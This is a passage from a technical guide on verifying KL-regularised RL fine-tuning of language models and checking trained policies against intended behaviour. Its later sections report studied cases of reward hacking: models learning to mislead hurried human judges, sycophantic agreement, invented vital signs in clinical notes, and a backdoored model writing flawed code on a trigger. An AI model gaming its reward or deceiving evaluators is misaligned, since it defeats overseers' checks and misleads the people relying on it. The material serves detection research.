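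Responses with equal rewards should have equal log-ratios. If the log-ratios of two correct answers differ by 3 nats, training has raised the probability of one relative to the other by a factor of about 20, although the reward favours neither. This check is the most useful part of the test when β is tiny. At β = 0.001, the optimum would separate right from wrong answers by 1,000 nats, which a real training run is unlikely to reach, but all correct answers should still have equal log-ratios.

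Some scatter is inevitable in long responses. If each of 1,000 tokens has an independent error of 0.1 nats in its log-ratio, the total has a standard deviation of 3.2 nats. Multiplying by β = 0.04 converts this to 0.13 on the reward scale, so the test could detect a missing reward gap of 1 but not one of 0.05.

### Implicit rewards and KLPO

*Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO, 2023) uses the same relation to define a policy's implicit reward as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Every policy is optimal for its own implicit reward, so the log-ratio test compares this reward with the one the engineer wrote. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) gives the relation for pairs of responses, where the unknown constant cancels. In the example, C's written reward is 2 points higher than A's, but its implicit reward is only 0.41 higher.

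*RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (Tang, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses the test as a training method. Its algorithm, AGRO, minimises the variance of $s$ across responses to the same prompt. When the policy is close to the optimum, dividing this variance by 2β approximates the shortfall without requiring $Z$. In the example, this gives 0.108, compared with the true value of 0.116.

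KLPO, from Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, trains on a related condition. It replaces the reference in the log-ratio with the sampling policy $\mu$ and fits

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)} = r(y) - c$$

by least squares, where $c$ is a constant for each prompt. The aim is to train on stale samples without multiplying by probability ratios, which engineers usually clip. Zhang also develops a version for single tokens that replaces the reward with the advantage. Its targets for the individual tokens do not generally multiply to give the target for the whole response.

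In KLPO, each new sampling policy moves the anchor, much as resetting the reference does. A good fit to KLPO's condition is therefore not evidence that a policy would pass the log-ratio test against the original reference. The support for KLPO so far is mathematical, and Zhang leaves large-scale experiments to future work.

### What the log-ratio test can miss

The test covers only the responses that the engineer scores. The trained policy in the example gives C 1% of the time, so 16 samples have an 85% chance of missing it. With only A and B on the plot, the slope would be 1.87, and the policy would appear to favour high rewards too strongly, even though it gives the best answer too rarely. A policy that always gives the same response passes trivially because the plot has only one point.

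Adding responses that the policy didn't generate helps. At the optimum the relation holds for every response, so the engineer can also score responses written by the reference model, an earlier checkpoint, a stronger model or a person. The policy only has to assign them probabilities.

A model may also be unable to represent the optimum, as in Dymetman's toy model, which could not use its first token when writing its last. The best policy the model can represent then fails the test, and the plot doesn't show whether the cause is this limit or poor training. Zhang notes that in such cases fitting the log-ratios and maximising the objective can lead to different policies. Fitting the log-ratios minimises their average squared error, while maximising the objective minimises the KL to the optimum, so a policy can fit the log-ratios better than another and still have a lower objective.

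Agents are also harder to check because the same tokens can earn different rewards but have only one log-ratio. Suppose an agent runs an unreliable program and earns 1 if the program finishes and 0 if it crashes. The formula's optimum would make crashes rarer, but Zhang points out that there may be no policy that can reach that optimum.

### Estimating the shortfall

To compute the shortfall itself, an engineer needs $\log Z$. For right-or-wrong rewards this is easy if the reference sometimes succeeds. With a success rate of $p$ on a prompt, $Z = 1-p+p\,e^{1/\beta}$, so for small β the best possible objective is approximately

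$$1-\beta\log\frac{1}{p}.$$

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the reference policy solves a problem 10% of the time, and β is 0.04. The highest achievable objective is then 0.908. A trained policy with an 80% success rate and a KL divergence of 3 nats from the reference has an objective of 0.8 − 0.04 × 3 = 0.68, which is 0.228 below the optimum. Dividing this shortfall by β gives the trained policy's KL divergence from the optimal policy, 5.7 nats.

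With a learned reward, $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference's responses, and a few rare, high-scoring responses can dominate it. The log of a sample average tends to be too low, which makes the policy look better than it is. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) also gives an upper bound on $\log Z$, which requires at least one exact sample from the tilted distribution. When the reward has a known maximum, rejection sampling can provide that sample. It draws responses from the reference and keeps each with probability $e^{(r-r_{\max})/\beta}$, though this can take hundreds of thousands of attempts.

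The paper used these bounds to measure how far PPO ended from the optimal policy on small models. In one task, a 33-million-parameter story model earned a reward equal to the log of a classifier's probability that its story was toxic, with β = 1. PPO ended 0.98 nats from the optimal policy, slightly closer than any other method tested. In another task, the model had to write 15 tokens leading into a given ending. PPO ended 19.4 nats from the optimal policy on average, while a method that trained on exact samples from the optimal policy reached 13.3. With β = 1, PPO's policy therefore scored about 6 nats lower on the objective than the other method's policy.

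### Checking the gradient

If a policy falls short, a check on a tiny model can show whether the training code is the cause. A model that writes ten binary digits has only 1,024 possible responses, so a program can compute the exact objective and its gradient by summing over all of them. The engineer then runs the real training code on many sampled batches without updating the model, averages the gradients and compares the average with the exact gradient. Shah and colleagues did this for the KL penalty with their model of zeros and ones.

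The check may miss incorrect code unless the policy differs substantially from the reference. In the earlier yes/no example, when the policy's probability of "yes" is 90%, using K3 in the loss gives a gradient of 0.400, while the correct gradient is 0.198. At 60%, the two gradients are 0.100 and 0.097, and when the policy equals the reference, both are zero.

Detecting the bias also requires enough samples. At 90%, the K3 gradient from a single response has a standard deviation of 1.07. Averaging over 10 responses leaves a standard error of 0.34, which is larger than the bias of 0.20. With 1,000 responses, the standard error falls to 0.034 and the bias is easy to detect.

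Later digits should depend on earlier ones, because otherwise the check can't show whether the code counts the KL from future tokens. The comparison is also worth repeating with the reward alone, the penalty alone, normalisation switched on, and several updates per batch. A discrepancy that appears only in the last case points to stale samples or clipping.

An engineer can also train a tiny model to the end and measure its distance from the known optimum. Tang and colleagues did this using responses sampled from the reference policy instead of the current policy. AGRO converged to the optimum, but an ordinary policy gradient with a KL penalty did not.

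### Measuring the KL

Reports of KL can mean the total over a response or the average per token. The objective uses the total, which is a sum over positions:

$$\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

An average KL divergence of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over a 100-token response and 10 nats over a 1,000-token response. If responses get longer during training, the total KL can rise while the per-token average stays constant.

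The plain estimate of the KL averages the log-ratios of the sampled tokens and can be negative. Zhang warns that replacing negative estimates with zero biases the average. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, recommend computing the exact KL between the two next-token distributions at each position and adding these up. The result is never negative, is correct on average and is no noisier than the plain estimate. It requires both models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary, which the models compute anyway.

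They compared estimators on a GPT-2 model trained to write positive film reviews, with one response to each of 512 prompts:

| Estimator | Average KL (nats) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain log-ratio (K1) | 6.76 | 0.16 |
| K3 on whole responses | 6.28 | 2.54 |
| Exact KL at each position | 6.76 | 0.11 |

The exact method reduces noise about as much as doubling the number of responses would. Amini and colleagues attribute the K3 estimate's low average to numerical instability. The estimate performed worst on prompts where the original model often wrote negative reviews and the trained model had nearly stopped writing them.

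Some systems save memory by storing probabilities for only the most likely tokens and merging the rest into one category. Zhang shows that this understates the KL by the total probability of the merged tokens times the divergence among them. If the merged tokens have a total probability of 1% and a divergence of 1 nat at every position, the estimate misses 10 nats over 1,000 tokens.

An accurate average KL can hide a large change at a single token. If one token's probability rises from 0.001% to 50%, that position contributes about 5 nats. Over a response of 1,000 otherwise unchanged tokens, the average is only 0.005 nats per token, yet that one token could determine whether the model refuses a request. Engineers should also log the largest per-token KL values and the upper percentiles, by position and by type of prompt.

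Reverse KL is also insensitive to lost behaviour. If the reference uses a certain method to solve problems 1% of the time and the policy never uses it, the reverse KL can be as low as 0.01 nats. Forward KL, which averages over the reference's responses, would be infinite. The comparison of PPO with other methods shows why it is useful to measure both. On toxic stories, PPO was the closest to the target when KL was averaged over PPO's own samples, but two of the other five methods were closer when it was averaged over the target's samples.

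### Control runs

A control run changes one part of training whose effect the written objective predicts.

| Control run | Prediction |
|---|---|
| β = 0 | The policy moves further from the reference and earns at least as much proxy reward |
| Clipping off, with the same number of updates | The optimum stays the same, though speed and stability may change |
| Coin-flip reward, β above zero | The optimum is the reference |
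| Constant reward, starting from a trained policy, β above zero | The policy returns to the reference |
| Reward and β both multiplied by 10 | The optimum stays the same |

If a run with a substantial β looks the same as one with β = 0, the penalty may not be working, as happens when the K1 estimator is used in the loss. The constant-reward run tests this more directly because only the penalty can then change the policy.

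Runs with coin-flip rewards need many seeds, so that the average drift can be compared with and without clipping over the same number of updates. A consistent difference is evidence that clipping introduces bias. A large spread between seeds with no shift in the average is evidence of noise.

*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) states the identity behind the last control. GRPO with its penalty in the loss fails this control. Its normalisation cancels the factor of 10 in the reward but not the one in β, so the penalty becomes ten times stronger. The factor of 10 can also make each update larger, unless the optimiser adjusts for gradient size, as Adam does, so the control should compare final policies, not learning speeds.

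### Training logs

Logging takes much less compute than control runs. Most training code already reports the fraction of tokens that clipping affects, though a single figure can be misleading.

The clip fraction may count every token outside the clipping range, including those that keep their gradient. It also averages over all tokens, which can hide a larger effect on rare ones. Suppose clipping removes the gradient from 20 of every 10,000 tokens (0.2%), and about 780 of the 10,000 are rare, as in Yao and colleagues' data. If half of the rare tokens have positive advantages and all 20 clipped tokens are among them, clipping removes about 5% of the upward updates on rare tokens. Separate counts by the sign of the advantage and the token's probability would reveal this.

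Logging the ratios at the first update on a batch is also useful, because any value other than 1 indicates a mismatch between the generator and the trainer.

Entropy is easy to log but hard to interpret alone, because a policy can have the right entropy and the wrong probabilities, as in the example with A, B and C. A sudden fall in entropy is still a useful warning, particularly when read with the clipping counts.

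For GRPO, the log should also include the share of groups that give no reward signal because all their rewards are equal. Bay and Yearick found that the share predicted from the prompts' success rates closely matched the actual share throughout a simulated training run. It's best to log all-correct and all-wrong groups separately, because a rise in their combined share could mean either that the model has mastered the problems or that it has started failing them.

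Groups with mixed results can also give a weak signal. Bay and Yearick calculate that, for a problem with a 5% success rate, groups of eight produce on average only 54% of the gradient that very large groups would. Reaching 95% takes groups of 69, compared with 11 for a problem the model solves half the time. If hard problems are not improving, the cause may therefore be the group size rather than the objective.

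### Best-of-n at the same KL

Best-of-n sampling offers a baseline that needs no training. It draws $n$ responses from the reference and keeps the one with the highest reward. Many papers plot its reward against a KL of

$$\log n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is 1.84 nats for $n=16$ and 3.17 for $n=64$. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that this is an upper bound and not, as many papers had assumed, the exact KL.

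The bound is accurate when the $n$ samples are unlikely to repeat. If no response has a probability above δ, the error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, which is 0.0005 nats for $n=16$ and δ of one in a million. But if the reference has only two equally likely answers, the true KL never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, while the bound grows without limit as $n$ increases. Real prompts with short factual answers, such as a question about the capital of France, also produce large errors.

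The error can reverse a comparison. In the example with A, B and C, the trained policy has a KL of 0.33 and an expected reward of 0.41. Best-of-5 has the same KL and a higher expected reward, 0.46. But the formula gives best-of-5 a KL of 0.81. An engineer who relied on the formula would instead compare the trained policy with best-of-2 or best-of-3, which have expected rewards of 0.21 and 0.30, and wrongly conclude that the trained policy was better than best-of-n at the same KL.

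Beirami and colleagues propose a more accurate estimate that uses ε, the reference's probability of the chosen response:

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n\Big(\log n+(n-1)\log(1-\varepsilon)-\frac{n-1}{n}\Big)+\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^n\big)\log\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}.$$

For best-of-5 in the example, the KL estimate averages 0.39. The conjecture that its average never falls below the true KL is unproven, but it held in tens of thousands of random numerical tests.

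For right-or-wrong rewards, the exact KL is easy to compute. If the reference succeeds with probability $p$ and ties are broken at random, best-of-n succeeds with probability $q=1-(1-p)^n$, and its KL is

$$q\log\frac{q}{p}+(1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

With $p$ at 10% and $n=64$, this is 2.29 nats instead of the formula's 3.17.

Best-of-n can also show that training has fallen short, without an estimate of $Z$. No policy has a higher objective than the optimum, so if best-of-n has a higher objective than the trained policy, the shortfall is at least the difference between them. In the example, best-of-3 has an expected reward of 0.30 and a KL of 0.12, so its objective is 0.18. The trained policy's objective is 0.08, so the shortfall is at least 0.10. The argument still holds if the KL is calculated from the formula, but the minimum shortfall may be smaller, because the formula can only understate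 best-of-n's objective.

A policy that does worse than best-of-n, as PPO did in Gao and colleagues' experiments, has not reached the optimum of the written objective, but the code may have no bug. Training can change the wording of responses in ways that add KL without affecting the reward, and this lowers the objective even if every gradient was correct.

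## How can the trained policy be checked against what people intended?

A policy can pass every test of its written objective and still behave in ways nobody wanted, because the objective contains a proxy reward. To detect this, someone has to judge the policy's responses by a standard that training did not use.

### Two scores over training

The basic check uses a fixed set of prompts from outside the training data. At the start of training and at several later checkpoints, the engineer samples responses to these prompts and scores them twice, once with the proxy reward and once with an independent judgement from people, a stronger model or an answer key. If the proxy score keeps rising while the independent score levels off or falls, as in Gao and colleagues' curves, the policy is probably exploiting errors in the proxy. With 250 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about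 3 points, so small changes between neighbouring checkpoints are weak evidence of a real difference.

The independent score can be computed during training without influencing it. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems with a language model as judge. The code also checked every response against the answer key and logged the result, but gave it zero weight in the reward. This let the researchers see how far the judge's scores differed from the answer-key results at every step.

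This measurement can fail if both scores contain the same errors. Suppose training leaves true quality unchanged but adds 1 point of error to the proxy score alone and another 1 point to both scores. The proxy score rises by 2 and the independent score by 1, so half of the proxy's improvement looks real even though quality hasn't changed. A judge built on the same base model as the reward model, or trained on the same preference data, is likely to share many of its errors. People can share them too, since the reward model learned from people's judgements.

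### When people are the judge

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people could still spot a model's wrong answers after RLHF. They used PPO to train 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In one, the model answered a two-choice question about a long story and argued for its answer. In the other, it wrote a program. For the story task, they tried two reward models, a general one trained on public chat preferences and one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments. The programming reward was 1 if the program passed the two simplest tests for the problem.

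The researchers then hired 35 people to judge the story answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 computing students to judge the programs, with ten minutes per program. The false positive rate is how often people accepted a wrong answer.

| Task and training reward | Change in human approval (points) | Human error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
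| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, so anyone tracking only approval would have seen progress where there was almost none. The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests for them, but its wrong programs often passed all of those tests. The programs were also harder to read, so the students relied on testing.

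In the programming task, people's verdicts correlated more strongly with the two-test reward (0.59) than with true correctness (0.49). The correlation between two people's verdicts was 0.63.

In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll later examined the code and disputed what the experiment shows about ordinary RLHF. They found that the training code cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to fewer than 500. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the story, so it could only reward arguments for sounding right.

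The critics reran the setting with the general reward model, using a newer Llama model, giving both models the full story and asking for reasoning before the answer. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they reintroduced the missing-text problem but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it did not fall as it had in their replication of the original setup. This last result weakens their claim that the missing text caused all of the reward hacking, because the hacking, as they define it, did not return when the text was missing again.

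Wen and colleagues say, in a reply included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, that truncation is common in popular training libraries. They also say they withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long document.

I think the critics are right that the story results provide little evidence about a well-run RLHF pipeline. But the critics reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, and the flaw was milder in the programming task, where about 30% of problem descriptions were cut short. The human error rates still hold for the models that Wen and colleagues trained. They are good evidence that people in a hurry, with little more information than the reward model had, do not provide an independent check.

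### Judging with more information

A judge can check the policy better if it has information that the reward model lacked. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that an answer that looks sourced can be distinguished from one that is sourced only when someone checks. Looking up the citation, reading the whole document or running tests that were not used in training will reveal errors that a quick reading misses.

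Collecting ratings again after people have learned more also helps. *RLHS* (2025) reports a study of shopping advice in which 200 participants decided whether to buy a product, rated their satisfaction, then received further information and rated it again. At first, the model trained on immediate feedback scored slightly higher (3.74 on average) than the model trained on simulated hindsight. Its ratings then dropped sharply ($p = 4\times10^{-9}$), and the model trained on simulated hindsight served people better in the end.

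Counting specific faults can reveal problems that an overall rating misses. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that more than 80% of a model's responses earned the top rating after RLHF, a large increase. But on a shopping benchmark, the model produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

### Which outputs should experts label?

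Expert judgements are expensive, so engineers often have experts label a small random sample of the current model's outputs, adjust an automatic judge until its judgements match the experts', and then train against the judge. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) shows why this can go badly wrong when the judge's errors are rare.

In their simplest model, good outputs have a true reward of 0 and the judge scores them correctly. Bad outputs have a true reward of −1, but the judge gives them a positive score. Suppose that the base policy produces bad outputs 1% of the time, the judge scores them 1, and β is 0.125. The judge looks accurate on base samples, because its error of 2 points affects only one output in a hundred, giving a mean squared error of 0.04. But the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a bad output by $e^{1/0.125}$, or 2,981:

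$$\frac{0.01 \times 2981}{0.01 \times 2981 + 0.99} \approx 0.97.$$

| | Base policy | Optimal policy under the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 1% | 97% |
| Average judge score | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Average true reward | −0.01 | −0.97 |

Labelling eight random outputs from the base policy would miss the problem 92% of the time, and labelling 100 would miss it 37% of the time.

Dandapanthula and colleagues prove a bound that separates two causes of the damage. Let $h$ be the experts' reward, $r$ the judge's reward after any correction, and ρ the distribution from which the labelled outputs come. Write $\pi_h$ and $\pi_r$ for the optimal policies under the two rewards, and let $J$ be the KL-penalised objective with $h$ as the reward. (Their paper uses β for the inverse of the penalty weight.) Then

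$$J(\pi_h) - J(\pi_r) \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\beta}\; C(\rho)\; \text{Var}_\rho(h-r).$$

The variance measures the judge's remaining error on the kind of outputs that experts labelled. The coverage factor $C(\rho)$ is large if some output that was rare among the labelled ones could become common after training. Each mixture of the two rewards has an optimal policy, and $C(\rho)$ is the largest ratio, across all these policies and all outputs, of the policy's probability for an output to ρ's.

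In the example, with labels from the base policy and an uncorrected judge, the variance is only 0.04, but the coverage factor is 97 because training raises the share of bad outputs from 1% to 97%. The bound is loose, at about 15 compared with a true loss of 1.5, but it correctly shows the cause.

Their remedy, envelope sampling, chooses outputs for labelling so as to keep the worst-case coverage factor as small as possible. For each output, it takes the highest probability that any plausible reward could give that output after training, then rescales these values to sum to 1. "Plausible" means within set limits of the current judge. If $s$ is the output's probability under the policy trained on the current judge, the value before rescaling is

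$$\frac{s}{s+(1-s)\,e^{-\sigma(s)/\beta}}, \qquad \sigma(s)=\min\left\{\frac{M}{\sqrt{s(1-s)}},\; S\right\},$$

where $M$ limits the typical disagreement between judge and experts and $S$ limits the largest. With limits just wide enough to include the true reward in the example, about half of the sampled outputs are bad and the coverage factor falls to 2. Eight labels would then miss the problem only 0.4% of the time.

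The engineer first trains a policy on the uncorrected judge, samples from it, and keeps rarer outputs at a higher rate than common ones. The engineer uses this policy only to find outputs worth labelling.

The saving grows when there are many kinds of bad output. If there are $K$ kinds and each label corrects the judge on only one kind, envelope sampling needs a number of labels proportional to $K\log K$. Sampling from the base policy needs about $1/\varepsilon$ times as many, where $\varepsilon$ is the base rate of bad outputs, so it needs roughly 100 times as many at a 1% rate. Real judges may generalise from a label to similar outputs, which would narrow the difference. Envelope sampling also assumes that the experts' reward lies within the chosen limits, which Dandapanthula and colleagues acknowledge is usually impossible to verify.

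### Clinical notes and sycophancy

They tested the method on Qwen3-4B, which wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctor-patient conversations. Qwen3-8B judged how complete the notes were. Its scoring instructions rewarded recorded vital signs, such as blood pressure, and the judge gave credit for plausible values that were not in the transcript. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrote the instructions after seeing eight labelled notes. The table gives results after 128 training updates, averaged over three seeds.

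| Notes written by | Three or more invented vital signs | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Model trained after labelling base samples | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Model trained after labelling envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

The original judge's completeness score rose for both trained models, so the proxy reward could not be used to tell which one was inventing data. Envelope sampling prevented the damage, but its gain of 0.007 over the untrained model is negligible.

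GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the quality scores and the labels in place of physicians. It comes from the same family as the model that rewrote the instructions, so the two could share errors about what makes a good note. A test with physicians would be much more convincing.

The sycophancy experiment is cleaner but more artificial. A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong answer. It could give only the correct answer or the user's, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The researchers calculated the optimal policy exactly instead of training one. At β = 0.25, optimising against the original judge raised the error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on base samples left the error rate above 33%, while 256 labels on envelope samples reduced it to 2.1%. Labelling both answers to every question took about 450 draws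 from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the base policy.

Labelling ordinary samples from the policy trained on the uncorrected judge is simpler, and it also worked in both experiments. In the clinical experiment the two approaches were similar because the researchers tuned envelope sampling to keep about 80% of that policy's outputs. The simpler approach can fail if the judge underrates good, common outputs, because the trained policy no longer produces them. It also did worse in tests where the judge overrated several rare outputs by different amounts. An engineer who can't run envelope sampling could cover much of the same range of outputs by labelling some from each policy.

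Correcting the judge also creates a new objective, so the new policy needs its own check. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves that when several answers tie for the best reward, a tiny change in the reward can switch the optimal policy from one answer to another. Adding an entropy term or a KL penalty to the objective prevents such jumps, but a weak KL penalty helps little in practice, because at a very small β even slight differences in reward change the optimal policy greatly.

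### Accuracy on the policy's own outputs

Engineers usually test a reward model on held-out pairs of responses from the starting model. During reinforcement learning, its accuracy on pairs from the current policy matters more. Engineers can measure this by sampling two responses to each prompt from the policy, asking an independent judge which is better, and counting how often the reward model agrees.

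This accuracy tends to fall as the policy moves away from the starting model. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives one reason. A reward model of limited capacity cannot match people's preferences everywhere, so training fits it best to the responses in its data. More comparisons of the starting model's responses will not fix this, because the best fit to those responses may be a poor fit to later ones. Training also pushes the policy toward high scores, including mistaken ones, so the reward model's errors on its responses are worse than if the policy had moved in a random direction.

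The paper demonstrates the decline in a toy task where the policy picks points on a plane and the reward model is a network with four hidden units. Accuracy dropped quickly as the policy moved, and the true reward rose and then fell. The researchers' remedy retrains the reward model on the same comparisons, giving each pair a weight of

$$\frac{\pi(y_w)\,\pi(y_l)}{\pi_1(y_w)\,\pi_1(y_l)},$$

where $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and rejected responses, π is the current policy and $\pi_1$ is the starting model. Pairs that the current policy would be likely to write therefore count for more. In the toy task, this restored accuracy near the current policy, and three rounds brought the policy close to the optimum.

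The evidence from language models is weaker. A 1-billion-parameter model's win rate on summaries rose from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6% with the full method. But the method also moves the KL reference each round, and in a single-seed comparison that change alone produced about two-thirds of the gain. To limit noise, the researchers raised the weights to the power 0.001. A pair that had become $e^{100}$ times as likely would therefore get at most 1.1 times the weight, so the reweighting cannot have had much effect.

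A reward model's accuracy can fall even if the reward model has not got worse, because reinforcement learning often makes a policy's responses more alike, and similar responses are harder to rank. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person agrees with even a perfect reward model only 55% of the time when the rewards of two responses differ by 0.2 points. Having two people judge the same pairs shows whether the pairs have become harder to rank. If the two people agree with each other as often as before but the reward model agrees with them less, the reward model has got worse.

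When a judge gives probabilities, engineers can also test its calibration, for example by checking whether 80% of the responses it rates at 0.8 are correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor did this for all 25,600 responses the policy wrote during a run. The average gap between the predicted probability and the actual frequency of correct responses was 0.074 for their judge and 0.141 for the same 27-billion-parameter base model read in the usual way, from its next-token probabilities. They found no sign of reward hacking.

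The judge did worse on problems that the starting model mostly failed. Its average estimated probability that a response was correct was 28%, but only 17% of responses were. Overconfidence is a problem here because correct answers are rare, so mistaken rewards can easily outnumber deserved ones. The runs lasted only 100 steps, and the company that built the judge conducted the study, so a longer independent test would be useful.

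### Warning signs inside the models

Some researchers monitor a model's internals for signs of reward hacking, which takes little effort because it needs no new labels during training. The main test of these signs is whether they reveal hacks that nobody knew about beforehand.

**Outliers in the reward model.** Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model, InfoRM, that compresses each response into a representation $z$ and tries to keep only what predicts people's preferences. They then measure how far $z$ lies from the representations of the supervised starting model's responses, which have mean μ and covariance Σ:

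$$D^2 = (z-\mu)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu).$$

If the starting model's representations follow a normal distribution, $D^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution, so each response can be given a p-value. Miao and colleagues flag responses with a p-value below 0.01 and use the share flagged to measure how severe the hacking is. Across four language models and 15 datasets, hacked responses were outliers, while normal responses from the same trained policies were not.

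These hacks arose during training instead of being planted, which counts in the method's favour. But GPT-4 classified the responses as hacks or not, so the results cover only hacks that GPT-4 could detect. The compression may also hide some hacks. If labellers never checked citations, whether a citation is real does not help to predict their preferences, so InfoRM's training objective favours discarding that information.

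A flag on a single response is weak evidence of a hack when hacks are rare. If one response in 1,000 is a hack and the test catches it, the test will also flag about 10 normal responses. A rise in the flagged share from 1% to 10% is much more informative, though it could also happen because the policy has learned a new and better style of answer.

**Hidden states of the policy.** Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, compared the policy's hidden states, the vectors it computes while processing text. In deep layers, responses with the same preference label had more similar hidden states than responses with different labels, and responses with similar hidden states tended to get similar rewards. Feeding these states into the reward model during training raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 5.2 to 8.0 points. These results are evidence that hidden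 states contain information about preferences, but they don't test whether hidden states can be used to detect reward hacking. The method also updates the reward model on pairs that the reward model itself ranked, which could reinforce its confident mistakes.

Wen and colleagues ran a detection test using a probe, a small classifier that reads hidden states. On models that had gone through RLHF, the probe did little better than guessing, even after the researchers improved it and tried many settings. A similar probe had scored 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%, on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code when a trigger appeared. One possible explanation is that the deliberately trained model represents its code as flawed, while the RLHF model does not represent its answer as wrong, so a probe for dishonesty would have nothing to detect.

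Another proposed signal is energy loss, which is how much the size of the hidden state shrinks in the model's final layer. Length, style and subject could all affect this number, so it needs the same validation against independently labelled responses before an engineer relies on it.

**Drift in weight updates.** *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines the change in each weight matrix since training began, $\Delta W_t = W_t - W_0$. It uses singular value decomposition to find the direction that accounts for most of the change, then compares that direction at steps 20 and 80. A similarity of 1 means the direction has not changed.

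The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems whose prompts contained a loophole. In a clean run, the average similarity was about 0.8 for nearly all types of weight matrix. In a run with reward hacking, it was about 0.2 lower, and in some layers it fell below 0.1. However, the researchers knew the loophole in advance, and comparing a clean run with a hacking run doesn't show how often a harmless change in training would cause the same drift. Comparing steps 20 and 80 would also reveal the hack only after the policy had learned it, because without protection the proxy reward levelled off near 0.9 within about 50 steps.

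The same idea was more useful for prevention. Deng and colleagues took the main directions of change from brief supervised training on clean data and restricted reinforcement learning to those directions. After two passes through the data, accuracy without the loophole was 51–53%, compared with zero for ordinary training. The method requires clean data for the task, which engineers often have for maths but may lack for open-ended chat.

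| Signal | Evidence | Tested on hacks unknown in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Outliers in InfoRM | Hacked responses stand out across 4 models and 15 datasets | Partly, because GPT-4 had to recognise the hacks |
| Probe on hidden states | 99.3% on planted flaws, near 50% after RLHF | Yes, and it failed |
| Similarity of hidden states | Tracks preferences and reward scores | No, used to improve the reward model |
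| Direction of weight updates | Similarity about 0.2 lower in a hacking run | No, one known loophole |

None of these signals can yet replace independent labels, but they could help to choose which responses to label. For example, experts could label all flagged responses and a random sample of the rest. The random sample is needed to estimate how many hacks the signal misses.

### Checks on the whole distribution

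Scoring responses one at a time can't show that they have all become alike. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a study by Pandey of deployed AI agents, in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5. Although RLHF didn't cause that drop, a policy that lost variety during training would also show no decline in its average scores.

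To check whether training has made a policy's responses less varied, an engineer can sample several responses to each prompt, group those that say the same thing, and calculate the share of pairs that match. Suppose ten responses to a request for a drink recommendation contain seven for coffee, two for tea and one for juice. Of the 45 possible pairs, 22 match (21 for coffee and one for tea), a share of 0.49. The inverse, about 2, is roughly the number of equally common answers that would produce the same share. If the starting model scored 4 on the same prompts, the policy has lost about half its variety by this measure. Both models need the same sampling settings, since a lower temperature also makes responses more alike.

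For tasks with correct answers, repeated attempts serve the same purpose. One policy might solve each of 100 problems 80% of the time, while another always solves 80 of them and never solves the other 20. Both have an accuracy of 80%. With five attempts per problem, the first would solve nearly all of them at least once, and the second would still solve 80.

A policy can give varied responses to each prompt and still repeat itself across prompts. For example, it might offer ten different story plots for every request but give the main character the same name in all of them. To detect this, evaluators can count the most common openings, names, phrases and recommendations across thousands of prompts and compare the counts with the starting model's. Detecting rare behaviour also requires large samples. If the starting model uses an approach 1% of the time, about 300 responses are needed for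 a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, so not finding it in 50 responses from the trained policy doesn't show that training removed it.

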